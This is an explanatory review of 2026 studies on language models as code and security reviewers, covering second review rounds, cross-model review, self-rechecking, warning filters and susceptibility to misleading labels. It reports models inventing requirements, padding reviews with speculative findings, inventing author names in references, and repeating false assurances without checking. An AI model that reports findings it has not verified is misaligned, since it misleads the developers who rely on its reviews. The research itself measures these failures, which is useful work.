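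More reviews do not always lead to better revisions. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), a model wrote solutions to programming problems and revised them once, using the findings of either one separate review or two independent reviews. With one review, 77% of the solutions passed their tests, and with two, 75% did, a difference within the noise.

### Pressure to report something new

Song's main explanation is pressure to produce findings. The first round catches the easy errors, which leaves few real ones, so a reviewer that has to look again reports speculative problems. In one run on a code file, Claude found three planted errors in the first round. In the second, it reported seven new findings, one of which was real. The other six included style suggestions, possible performance problems and hypothetical edge cases.

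The averages fit about as well with a simpler account, in which the second reviewer was no more likely than the first to raise a false alarm, but the real errors it found were mostly ones the first had already found. False alarms made up 56% of the findings in a single review and 55% of the roughly six findings per item that the question-and-answer round added. The share of new real errors fell from 28% to about 7%, while the share of repeats rose from 15% to 38%.

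Almost half of the planted errors remained after the first review and about two per item after the second, so the reviewer had run out only of errors that it could detect. The independent-review condition produced the most false alarms, even though its reviewer didn't know that the item had been reviewed before and so can't have been responding to pressure to add to an earlier list.

Experiments that change the request and keep the code the same give better evidence for pressure. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models rejected correct programs mainly because they made unverified claims about how the code would fail or invented requirements. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated an earlier experiment by Jin and Chen with six newer models. Asking for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict raised the share of correct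 programs that the models rejected by 5.4 percentage points. After Farrag corrected more of the labels, the increase was from 3.7% to 5.9%. The wording of a request can still push a model towards finding fault, but the effect was much smaller than in Jin and Chen's experiment, where the average increase was 18.8 points.

A reviewer asked for more defects can also report none. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, Calboreanu (2026) had Claude agents check 7,152 lines of written instructions for an automated system and corrected the errors after each round. Over nine rounds, the agents found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects. The counts don't fall steadily because some corrections introduced new inconsistencies and the later rounds compared more files with one another. Each round therefore covered changed material, unlike Song's. The study covers one system,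 audited by its own author, and has no single thorough pass for comparison.

### Drift from the work to the conversation

Song found the second proposed cause in a pilot on ten items. The prompt for the question-and-answer round also included an instruction to check whether the author's answers were correct. In one case, three of the four new findings criticised the answers, for instance for mixing up two data types in a suggested fix. Such a criticism may well be right, but it counts as a false alarm because the mistake is in the answer, not in the file. Song calls this review target drift.

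Song then rewrote the prompt to tell the reviewer that the answers were for reference only and that it should look for errors in the item itself. False alarms fell from 11.4 per item to 10.5. Song infers that the problem is partly structural, because a model attends to a conversation in its context whatever the instructions are.

Drift explains some of the false alarms but probably not most of them. The question-only reviewer had no answers to criticise and still raised more false alarms than the reviewer that saw the answers (9.17 against 8.47). The independent reviewer saw no conversation. In the pilot, F1 fell from 0.366 with one round to 0.270 with two and 0.216 with three, and Song dropped the three-round version from the main experiment.

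The history of a discussion can also mislead models that review real code. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,269 reviews from software projects in which developers had discussed and revised the code over at least two rounds. They gave seven models the current code and the earlier discussion, then sorted the models' mistakes by cause. In 32.5% of the false alarms, the model reported a defect that the developers had already fixed. Another 27.8% were suggestions or speculation presented as defects. In 6.5% of the missed defects, the model had accepted a developer's claim from the discussion without checking the code.

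Most models scored lower in later rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from an F1 of 0.65 in the second round to 0.52 in the ninth, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.60 in both. Code that needs nine rounds is probably harder to review, so the length of the discussion may not be the only cause of the lower scores. Security and privacy problems made up 0.63% of the defects.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

Song's baseline comes from a companion study, *Cross-Context Review*, which used the same 30 items to test whether a reviewer does better without seeing the conversation that produced the work. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each item under four conditions. Song has since published a revised version with weaker conclusions, and the table uses the revised figures.

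| Condition | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 on code files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The item only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 40.7% |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 37.0% |
| Fresh session with the request | The item and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 34.1% |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 31.9% |

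These scores are lower than those of the later experiment, even for the identical fresh-session condition, because Song afterwards changed the program that matches findings to planted errors. The two sets of scores can't be compared directly.

The first version reported that a fresh session clearly beat a single review in the same session. Song later found that 92% of the descriptions in one run of the same-session condition appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Nobody could confirm that the model had produced them, so Song dropped the run. Without it, the fresh session's advantage over a single same-session review is 1.5 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.26). The fresh session still beats a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), although the two tied in the last of the three runs.

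The case for a fresh session is strongest when someone wants a second opinion from a model that has already reviewed its own work. These data don't show that a fresh session matters for a first review. Even that result is uncertain, because many of the fresh-session reviews were in English and the same-session ones were in Korean. The program compared their wording with Korean descriptions, so it may have missed some correct English findings.

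The second same-session review produced about as many findings as the first (5.5 per item against 5.6), but fewer of them were real. The prompt may explain this. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports that the experiment's script told the model that it might have missed something and should concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before. This instruction steers the model away from errors it has already found. If Song scored only the second list, as the lower recall suggests, the model lost credit for following the prompt.

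A second fresh review can be useful when it checks for different kinds of errors. Song had Claude sessions review the draft of *Cross-Context Review*. The first found 15 errors, mostly in the numbers and the structure. The second checked the references and found 10 more problems, including seven entries with invented or incorrect author names. Song doesn't report the number of false alarms.

### A second review by a different model

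If two reviews by the same model mostly find the same errors, a different model might find others. Song tested this on the same 30 items in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, published in October 2026. The outside reviewers were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Including the earlier same-model reviews, the study covers 900 sessions.

As a single reviewer, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of about 32%, against 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session, but the difference was not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0% or 27.0%, depending on whether it saw the original request, so it did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Claude did better than GPT-5.4 on the code files (40.7% against GPT-5.4's best score of 37.2%), mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. GPT-5.4 did much better on the tutorials.

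Pairs of reviews differed more. One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), significantly more than the 64 (42.7%) found by two Claude reviews with the same number of calls. But on the 145 errors for which both pairs had complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, nearly as many as the mixed pair's 82. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the gain came from using a different model or a better one. The Claude runs also varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison uses the best of them.

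These totals include only real findings. Judging by the published averages, GPT-5.4 raised about five false alarms per item and Claude about three. Replacing the second Claude review with a GPT-5.4 review added 21 real findings and, by this rough estimate, some 60 false alarms, or about three per real finding. That is much lower than the 8 to 12 per real finding from a second round by Claude, though the two experiments matched findings differently.

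Song sorted the outside models' 1,995 false alarms by keyword and attributed 187 to gaps in the models' knowledge. In 136 of those, the reviewer objected that a feature or tool did not exist, although it did. The reviewers' severity ratings did little to distinguish real findings from false alarms, because the outside models rated 70% of their real findings and 55% of their false alarms as major or critical.

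Whether a review helps can depend on which model reviews which. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems. A reviewer then read each solution without running it and returned a final version, corrected if necessary. A hidden test suite scored every solution before and after review, so the results cover both the solutions that review fixed and those it broke.

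| Writer | Reviewer | Right before review (of 116) | Wrong solutions repaired | Right solutions spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 104 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106 |

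Claude's solutions were correct so often that a reviewer could improve them overall only if its correction rate was more than 10.6 times its corruption rate. GPT-5.5's ratio was 2.4. Claude repaired as many of its own solutions as GPT-5.5 did but spoiled only three, so the number of correct solutions did not change. Either reviewer improved GPT-5.5's weaker solutions. These rates do not carry over to vulnerability reports, because the reviewers rewrote programs instead of listing flaws.

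### Planted errors and security flaws

Song wrote all three studies alone, and also wrote the prompts, supervised the planting of the errors and scored the results. The studies share the same 30 items, so they do not independently confirm one another. The March experiment on second rounds used a single model, with no human reviewers for comparison.

Few of the planted errors are security flaws. One tutorial on login tokens signs two kinds of token with the same key, which is a real weakness. More typical examples are a calendar function that counts Saturdays as working days and a talk that credits OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic created. Finding a missing bounds check in a C function is a different task. The code-only scores are also based on only 50 errors.

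The scoring also assumes that each item has no errors beyond the planted five. Claude wrote the items, and any unplanned error it made counts as a false alarm when a reviewer reports it. In the experiment on second rounds, Song checked 20 borderline cases by hand and all 20 were false, but the experiment produced more than 2,000 false alarms. In Farrag's study, the models seemed to reject 20.3% of the correct programs under the original scoring when they also had to explain and fix them. With corrected labels and a cleaned set of programs, the figure was 5.9%. Farrag found defects in 79 programs that an initial audit had passed as correct. If some of Song's false alarms are real defects, the true ratio for a second round is lower than 8 to 12 false alarms per real finding, by an unknown amount.

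Song comes closest to vulnerability detection in a small case study in the October paper. Three models audited two C libraries of 8,900 and 3,100 lines, each reviewing as an attacker, a defender and a software architect in turn. Two models in the same role shared on average 15% of their combined findings, and one model in two different roles shared 23%. Nobody checked which findings were real, so the low overlap could mean that the reviews complement each other or that they contain different false alarms.

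All of Song's second rounds were search rounds, so none could remove a false alarm. After the first review, the average item had 5.2 false alarms on its list and 2.4 planted errors missing from it. A round that checked the list for false alarms would therefore have had more than twice as many mistakes to work on as a search round. The next section covers checking rounds on a production codebase.

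## Models rechecking their own findings on a production codebase

Song's second reviewers searched for more errors, whereas a checking round can remove false alarms but may also discard real flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) measured both effects on production software in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* When rechecking their work, the models rejected 1,232 of their own reports, more than half of which were correct. They still lost only about 10% of their real findings, partly because many of the rejected reports duplicated findings the model had kept.

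The software, code-named Conduit, is a gateway that passes requests from applications to language model providers. The researchers analysed about 150 of its TypeScript files. The source code is public, so the models may have seen it in training, but nobody had published its flaws at the time, which makes it less likely that a model had memorised them.

### Scanning, investigating and rechecking

The researchers used DeepSec, an open-source scanner from the web-hosting company Vercel, which works in three stages. The scan uses fixed text patterns to pick out files likely to contain a flaw. In the investigation, an agent (a model that can open files and search the code) reads those files in batches and reports each finding with a severity and an explanation. In the recheck, the same model reviews its own findings in a new session.

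The recheck is a fresh-session review. The prompt tells the model to read the whole file, follow the input from where it enters, and construct a concrete attack. If the model can't construct one, it should suspect a false alarm, and if it can't decide, it should answer "uncertain". It is not allowed to run the code. Only findings that the model again calls real go on to the next step.

Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 combinations of model and agent software twice each. They then merged reports of the same flaw and had a model from a different family review the source code for each new finding. Each new finding also needed a test program that reproduced the problem on a local copy. This left 265 distinct security flaws and 511 ordinary bugs. The most productive combination, which used GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, found 160 of the 265 security flaws over its two runs.

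The recheck left many false alarms in place. Galea Curmi and Wilde define the false-report rate as the share of kept findings that the later review rejected, could not settle or could not reproduce. For security findings, this rate ranged from 5.5% for a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro to 34.5% for MiniMax-M3, and it was above 20% for 11 of the 24 configurations.

### What the models rejected

To find out how many real findings the recheck had discarded, the researchers went back to the 1,350 reports that 12 of the configurations had dropped over both runs. Of these, 118 had no recorded verdict. The models had explicitly rejected the other 1,232, of which the later review classified 680 as real, 541 as false and 11 as uncertain. After merging repeats within each run, the researchers counted 455 real findings that the models had rejected and not kept in another form, compared with 3,979 that the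 models had kept.

Both totals seem to include ordinary bugs as well as security flaws. The published averages for these 12 models add up to about 3,970 kept findings with bugs included and fewer than 2,000 without them. The 10% loss therefore covers both kinds of finding, and the loss for security flaws alone could be higher or lower.

The models' judgement was better than chance, as about 44% of the reports they rejected were false, compared with roughly 15% of the findings they kept. But real findings outnumbered false ones before the recheck, so even a fairly selective check discarded many real ones. By the published rates, the 12 models kept about 700 false or unconfirmed findings. If each of the 541 rejected false reports was a separate false alarm, the recheck raised precision from about 78% to 85%, and the models made only 86 more right decisions than wrong ones. Some of the 541 were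 probably repeats, so the true difference may be close to zero or negative.

Results differ greatly between models, which the averages don't show. In the table, dropped reports include those without a verdict, and the last two columns are averages over two runs.

| Model | Reports dropped | Later judged real | Later judged false | Share of its real findings kept | False-report rate, kept security findings |
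|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 6 | 3 | 98.2% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 12 | 7 | 5 | 97.8% | 10.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 96.8% | 8.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 61 | 40 | 19 | 96.8% | 13.9% |
| Inkling | 98 | 34 | 64 | 93.1% | 27.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 109 | 65 | 43 | 93.0% | 15.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 254 | 189 | 62 | 91.4% | 16.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 184 | 108 | 73 | 87.2% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 161 | 104 | 57 | 81.8% | 8.8% |
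| Muse Glimmer 30B | 144 | 63 | 79 | 80.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 209 | 86 | 122 | 79.4% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 66 | 33 | 77.4% | 5.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost the same false-report rate, but DeepSeek V4 Pro discarded more than a fifth of its real findings, while GPT-5.6 Sol discarded fewer than one in fifty. Someone who saw only the final reports would think the two models equally careful. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped just 9 reports and kept 338 real findings, so its low rate must come almost entirely from the investigation. The recheck only harmed Grok 4.6's results, since all nine reports the model dropped were real.

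Strict models were not always accurate. DeepSeek V4 Flash dropped 209 reports and lost a fifth of its real findings, yet 30% of the security findings it kept were still false or unconfirmed. GLM-5.3-Flash dropped 189 correct reports but lost only about 40 distinct findings, because most of those reports repeated findings it had kept.

Using several models recovers most of the real defects that any one of them rejects. Only 27 of the rejected reports were confirmed defects that no other run had found. Most models also lost more defects to chance variation between runs than to rejection. On average, a single run found 68% to 91% of the security flaws that the same model found in two runs.

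### The later review as a standard of truth

The count of 680 wrongly rejected reports depends on the accuracy of the review that produced it, and models did much of that review. A model compared each rejected report with the defects already on the confirmed list, and most of the 680 counted as real because they matched one. Only 88 rejected reports passed the review and the test stage as apparently new defects.

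Galea Curmi and Wilde say the hardest part of scaling up the study is matching reports to flaws. Models describe the same flaw in different words, and one report can combine several flaws. If the matching model accepts a vague or partly wrong report because it concerns the right function, the models' losses look larger than they were. The review can also err in the other direction, because a real flaw counts as unconfirmed if no test program reproduced it.

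A successful test shows that the code behaves as the report says, but the maintainers may have blocked the attack outside the code, for instance with network rules, or may have accepted the risk. The recheck prompt told models not to report a missing extra safeguard if a main protection still stopped the attack, so some of the rejections counted as mistakes may reflect a stricter standard than the later review used. The researchers say that maintainers' feedback also indicated that the models usually overstated severity.

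The same procedure, applied to other open-source projects, led to reports that later received CVE numbers, including one in Axios, a widely used JavaScript library for web requests. This is some evidence that the procedure finds real flaws, but it doesn't show how often the procedure is wrong, because the researchers publish no error rate from a sample that people labelled independently.

Each model in the experiment rechecked only its own findings, so it is unclear whether a different model would have thrown out fewer real ones. Galea Curmi and Wilde leave testing a single judge for all models to future work. The models also ran in different agent programs with different reasoning settings, which may explain part of the variation in strictness.

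### Program context before the first verdict

In the second half of the study, Galea Curmi and Wilde gave the model more context before its first verdict. As in the 2023 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, this context included facts extracted from the code, here by CodeQL. It listed entry points, which functions call which, where outside input arrives, and where that input could do damage.

The researchers compared three conditions. The minimal prompt asked the model to do little more than review the code for vulnerabilities. The engineered prompt, DeepSec's own, added a role, a severity scale, a table of flaw types and a list of protections to look for before reporting. The third condition added the CodeQL context to the engineered prompt. The four models ranged from Google's small Gemma-4-31B to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table gives confirmed security findings per run, with false-report rates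 in brackets. The researchers weighted the findings in the last column by severity, from 5 points for a critical flaw to 2 for a low one.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt with CodeQL context | Change in severity-weighted findings, minimal prompt to CodeQL context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 (32.3%) | 21.0 (20.8%) | 25.5 (32.9%) | +86% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 (13.3%) | 71.5 (28.4%) | 42.0 (29.4%) | +36% |
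| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 (18.4%) | 91.5 (11.2%) | 87.0 (18.3%) | +20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 (10.0%) | 86.5 (6.5%) | 80.0 (5.3%) | +2% |

The last column shows the paper's main result, that weaker models gained more. But that comparison changes both the prompt and the context, and the middle columns show that most of the gain came from the prompt. Adding the CodeQL context to the engineered prompt helped only Gemma, and GLM-5.1 found about 30 fewer flaws with it. But Gemma's false-report rate also rose, from 21% to 33%. By these rates, Gemma added 4 or 5 real findings per run and about 7 false or unconfirmed ones.

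Two runs per condition are too few to confirm the smaller differences. With the minimal prompt, GPT-5.5 found 88 flaws in one run and 72 in the other. GPT-5.5 had its highest average, 91.0, with a call graph from a different tool, but that is only 4.5 above its average with the engineered prompt.

The researchers also let the models retrieve parts of the call graph on demand. GPT-5.5 did so in every batch of files, 259 times over two runs, but found 77.5 flaws per run, compared with 91.0 when it received the same tool's full graph at the start. Gemma did so in only 3 of 32 batches in each run. Extra turns did not help here, though the researchers warn that this may depend on how this particular tool worked.

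They repeated the CodeQL comparison on 21 C and C++ files with known flaws, this time telling the model which file to examine. All four models found one or two more flaws with the context than with DeepSec's base set-up. This is encouraging, but the difference is small and the flaws were already public.

In all of these conditions, only the investigation step received the context. The model that rechecked the findings worked from the code again, without the call graph.

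### Where false alarms come from in whole projects

A recheck can remove a false alarm only if the model can discover what was wrong with it, so the cause of the alarm matters. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, sorted 5,896 false alarms by cause. The alarms came from 11 tools scanning 24 open-source projects or parts of them. Five were specialised systems built on language models, two were general coding agents (OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code), and four were conventional static analysers.

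In 63% of the false alarms, the tool mistook a harmless place in the code for a dangerous one, for example by treating trusted data as hostile input. Another 15% came from failing to follow the program across functions and files, and 9% from overlooking a check or a clean-up step. IRIS running on GPT-4 produced almost a third of all the false alarms, which accounts for much of the 63%. For CodeQL, the most common cause was incomplete tracing across functions, at 36%.

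A recheck could catch some errors and miss others. One model assumed that a variable named "new" held newly allocated memory whose allocation might have failed, and it kept that assumption for the rest of its analysis. The material it was analyzing contained evidence against the assumption, so a second reader might have noticed the mistake. In another case, Claude Code reported a memory leak in the Linux kernel because a function could return early without releasing a buffer. The function's caller releases the buffer, so a reviewer that reread only the function would confirm the leak.

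Some of these systems already include a checking step, but most of their sampled warnings were still false. In RepoAudit, a model validates each suspicious path before reporting it. With GPT-5.4, 95% of RepoAudit's sampled warnings on C and C++ projects were false. IRIS also has a model re-evaluate each candidate. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-4 in IRIS, the average number of warnings per Java project fell from 232 to 22, but 79% of the sampled warnings were still false.

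The general agents raised far fewer alarms. Codex reported 44 warnings, 9 of them false, and Claude Code reported 131, 103 of them false. Li, Jiang and colleagues suggest that Codex did better because it investigated more, making 32 tool calls per warning to Claude Code's 21. But Claude Code made almost twice as many calls overall, and its ratio is lower because it reported about three times as many warnings. The two agents also ran on different models.

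Codex also labelled the warnings as real or false, including its own. The researchers checked 621 of the labels by hand and agreed with 94%. They sampled up to five real and five false warnings per tool and project, which would include all 44 of Codex's own, so its approval of them probably explains little of its lead. The labels for causes were less reliable, with 88% of 425 correct.

### Models as filters for static-analysis warnings

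Models can also recheck warnings from conventional static analysers. These tools raise so many false alarms that developers often ignore their warnings, and a model could discard the obvious false alarms before developers see them. Three studies from 2026 tested this. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gave warnings to agents running on several models. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 433 warnings from the technology company Tencent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 200 warnings about Android device drivers.

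| Warnings and filter | False alarms removed | Real flaws discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Xiong and Zhang, artificial Java programs, Claude Sonnet 4 agent | about 94% | 22% |
| Xiong and Zhang, 48 warnings on real Java projects, GPT-5 agent | 93% | 67% |
| Xiong and Zhang, 50 warnings on recent C/C++ projects, Claude Sonnet 4 agent | 95% | 4% |
| Du and colleagues, Tencent code, best method on four models | 94–98% | 12–25% |
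| Li, Zhou and colleagues, drivers, GPT-5.5 decides | about 73–82% | 28–45% |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues, drivers, static analyser decides | 49–64% | 0% |

These studies usually emphasise the figures in the middle column, but those in the right-hand column can lead to a very different conclusion. Xiong and Zhang's best result on real Java projects came from an agent running on GPT-5, which recognised 28 of 30 false alarms but also dismissed 12 of 18 real flaws. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 recognised only 21 of 31 false alarms but dismissed only 2 of 19 real flaws, a result most security teams would prefer.

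On the artificial programs, the share of flaws the Claude agent discarded depended on their type. It discarded about 1% of the SQL injections, where the evidence is a visible path from input to database, but 77% of the weak cryptography cases and 85% of the weak hashing cases. Xiong and Zhang suggest that the agent sometimes treated these as matters of good practice instead of exploitable flaws. A developer could use such a filter on injection warnings but not on cryptography warnings.

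Xiong and Zhang also tested whether the agent did better because it had several turns. On the recent C and C++ projects, the agent identified 21 of 22 false alarms, while a single prompt identified 8. The single prompt still identified only 8 when it included every file the agent had opened, and the agent identified 9 when limited to one turn. The gain therefore came from choosing what to read next based on what the model had just read, not from the amount of code. However, most of the false alarms that the agent identified with several turns but not with one were warnings about unused variables, which require checking whether the variable appears anywhere else. Several turns may help less in deciding whether an attacker can reach a flaw.

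More turns made the weaker DeepSeek Chat worse. In 145 cases, it correctly dismissed a warning when answering a single prompt but called the warning real when running as an agent. In its notes on these cases, the agent mentioned other problems, such as error messages that reveal too much or missing cookie settings. Its task was to check one warning, but it had started looking for anything wrong with the file.

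Plain prompts did poorly at Tencent. Claude Opus 4 with a basic prompt removed 26% of the false alarms and discarded 17% of the real bugs. The best method used static analysis to extract the conditions under which the program could reach the suspected bug, then had the model judge whether those conditions could all be true at once. It removed nearly all the false alarms, but its recall of 75% to 88% was below the 90% that Du and colleagues say companies expect. They recommend using it to replace one round of human review, but not all human review.

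At Tencent, when a developer dismisses a warning, a second reviewer examines it again. Accepted warnings get no second review, so the extra effort goes where a mistake would hide a bug. DeepSec's recheck has no such safeguard. Interviewees estimated that each round of human review takes about 10 minutes per warning, while each of the models takes less than two minutes and costs at most 12 cents per warning.

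Li, Zhou and colleagues explain why dismissing a warning is harder than confirming it. One execution that triggers the error confirms a bug, but a dismissal is correct only if no possible execution can trigger it. A model's explanation may sound convincing without establishing that. In one of their examples, a check just before a memory write rejects values above 16 but accepts negative numbers, some of which the program later converts into positive numbers that are too large. The check makes the write look safe, and earlier filtering by a language model and a manual review had both missed the bug.

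In the Evident system, the model writes a small program that sets up the relevant driver code, and Frama-C, a static analyser, rather than the model, determines whether the error can occur in it. Evident discards the warning only if Frama-C rules the error out for every input the program allows. To keep the model from excluding dangerous inputs, the system leaves the relevant numbers unrestricted and checks that the program follows the path in the original warning.

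With each of four models, Evident discarded 78 to 102 of the 160 false alarms and none of the 40 real bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the decision itself, it discarded 11 to 18 of the real bugs, but it was 2 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate than Evident because it removed more false alarms. Accuracy is again a poor guide, since a filter that dismissed all 200 warnings would have been 80% accurate. Evident's checks on the small program do not guarantee that the program preserves every dangerous execution, and 40 bugs are too few to rule out that Evident occasionally discards a real one.

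Studies of such filters mostly report end results. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) points out that these studies do not separate how a model treats correct evidence from how it treats incorrect evidence. A filter that keeps a real flaw may have verified it, or may have accepted the analyser's report without checking it.

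## How an earlier verdict or a leading phrase changes the next answer

In a second turn, a model reads the code along with text about it, such as a tool's report, the user's opinion or the model's own first verdict. This text may change the next verdict, whether or not the text is true. Researchers can measure the effect by changing only this text and keeping the code the same. Three studies from 2026 did this, two with vulnerabilities and one with code smells, which are signs of poor design rather than security flaws.

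### Labels from an earlier analysis

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (*Words Speak Louder Than Code*, 2026) gave eight models the 435 PrimeVul pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. A neutral prompt asked whether the code was safe or vulnerable. Other prompts added a statement about an earlier automated analysis, either a label ("SAFE" or "VULNERABLE") or a passed or failed check. Some described the code's author as experienced or inexperienced, and some presented the task differently. Every function in a condition got the same statement, so a label was wrong for half of them.

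Each table cell gives the share of vulnerable functions that the model flagged, then the share of repaired functions that it flagged. Some of the Claude figures are calculated from published differences.

| Model | No earlier result | Labelled "SAFE" | Labelled "VULNERABLE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% / 63% | 61% / 51% | 89% / 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% / 86% | 90% / 89% | 81% / 78% |
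| Llama 3.3 | 52% / 49% | 28% / 23% | 69% / 68% |
| Llama 4 | 91% / 91% | 82% / 81% | 91% / 90% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33% / 28% | 20% / 18% | 46% / 39% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 39% / 38% | 21% / 20% | 49% / 44% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 82% / 83% | 85% / 88% | 76% / 74% |

The labels greatly changed how often most models flagged code, but the rates for vulnerable and repaired functions rose and fell together. The share of right verdicts stayed between 48.5% and 54.9% for all seven models in all three conditions. An eighth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged 4 points more vulnerable functions and 5 points more repaired ones with the "VULNERABLE" label than with "SAFE". Across all 48 combinations of model, type of statement and wording, each extra point of recall came with almost exactly one extra point of false alarms. Shahriar and colleagues compare this effect to a volume knob, because the words changed how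 readily a model flagged code without changing how well it told vulnerable code from sound code.

However, the test's design made that result likely. The models could barely tell the two versions apart under the neutral prompt, so they had little skill that a label could improve or reduce. The prompt also limited explanations to ten words and told the models not to write out their reasoning. A model that could judge these functions well might lose accuracy by following a wrong label, or might ignore the label.

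It can be reasonable to follow a label, since a failed check is a fair reason to look harder. Shahriar and colleagues answer that a closer look at sound code should not produce more false alarms, but that holds only for a reviewer who can tell by reading whether the code is sound. One who can't would reasonably rely on the label and flag more code, sound or not. The models' explanations are better evidence that they weren't looking harder. In one condition, GPT-5.2 correctly changed nine verdicts from safe to vulnerable after a statement about the author, but it named the real flaw in only two cases and was partly right in two more. In one of the other five, the real flaw was an assertion that bad input could trigger, but GPT-5.2 reported a dangling pointer that did not exist.

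How the task was presented had the largest effect. Averaged over the models, the gap in recall between the two opposite versions was 33.2% of neutral recall for task presentation, 23.5% for earlier results and 18.4% for descriptions of the author. Asking a model to find violations of secure-coding guidelines raised recall by 16 points over the neutral prompt, while asking it to verify compliance lowered recall by 3.5 points. A follow-up question that asks for violations would probably also produce more findings and more false alarms.

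The two descriptions of a security engineer and a junior developer changed Claude's recall by less than one point, but only because changes in individual verdicts mostly cancelled out, with 12 vulnerable functions changing verdict in one direction and 15 in the other. GPT-5.2 flagged less code when the prompt explicitly labelled it "VULNERABLE", and the researchers could not explain why. The labels changed recall by an average of 19.7 points for flaws that require following a program's state, such as division by zero, and 12.6 points for flaws with a visible pattern, such as freeing memory twice.

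### Claims that the model could check

*Trusting the Tool* tested claims about particular lines of code, which a reviewer can check, unlike a bare label. The researchers built an analyser for C and C++ that lists each risky operation in a function, the checks that protect it, and anything the function does not guarantee. They gave models these notes along with the code, and falsified the notes in some conditions. In a false assurance, the notes listed a missing check as present, for instance on a line that only returned an error code. In a false alarm, they listed the check added by a repair as missing. A careful reader could refute either one from the function alone.

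The study used 916 PrimeVul pairs, 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits. True notes raised accuracy by only about two points for the two configurations that received all of them. False notes had opposite effects depending on what they claimed. On 83 vulnerable functions, deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws with true notes and 64% with false assurances. On 67 repaired functions, it correctly cleared 67% with true notes and 79% with false alarms. The false alarms directed the model to the operation in question, where it found the check.

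The researchers then recorded a prediction and ran seven more models. In four of them, false assurances significantly lowered the share of flaws found, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the 11 configurations. Averaged over the seven new models, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The two effects were therefore not equal and opposite. One exception, Kimi K2.6, flagged most functions regardless of the notes, so neither kind had much room to change its verdicts.

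The 11-point loss for deepseek-chat probably overstates the harm done by the false claim itself. The comparison was with true notes about the same operations, which include a true warning when the function is vulnerable. Replacing that warning with a false assurance also removes a useful hint. True notes on the relevant operations had raised deepseek-chat's detection of flaws by about 6 points over no notes, although that gain was not statistically significant.

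### Why the models accepted assurances

The written answers suggest that the models checked alarms more often than assurances. For example, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms and 28% of the false assurances, according to a word-matching rule that undercounts somewhat. Models usually responded to an alarm by finding the line and quoting the check, but more often repeated an assurance as fact and examined it no further.

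The researchers also tested whether false assurances are harder to refute than false alarms, since showing that a check is absent takes more work than pointing to one that is present. Asked only to check each claim against the code, deepseek-chat refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually refute an assurance when asked. Some difference remained. Among 57 pairs with both kinds of note, the model refuted every false claim in 48 repaired functions but in only 36 vulnerable ones.

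It also rejected 45% of the true warnings it checked, but only 2% of the true assurances. A separate check is therefore not neutral, and a pipeline that used one to discard warnings would lose some real ones.

The researchers tried eight ways of getting models to check assurances as well as alarms. Three used a separate call to check the claims. The table shows results for the two most promising on vulnerable functions with false assurances.

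| Change | Model and functions | Flaws found | Functions gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurances reworded as claims to verify | deepseek-chat, original set | 64% → 82% | 16 / 1 |
| Assurances reworded as claims to verify | deepseek-chat, new set | 38% → 45% | 10 / 5 |
| Separate check, refuted claims shown | deepseek-chat, development set | 59% → 72% | 18 / 5 |
| Separate check, refuted claims shown | deepseek-chat, final test set | 54% → 66% | 23 / 6 |
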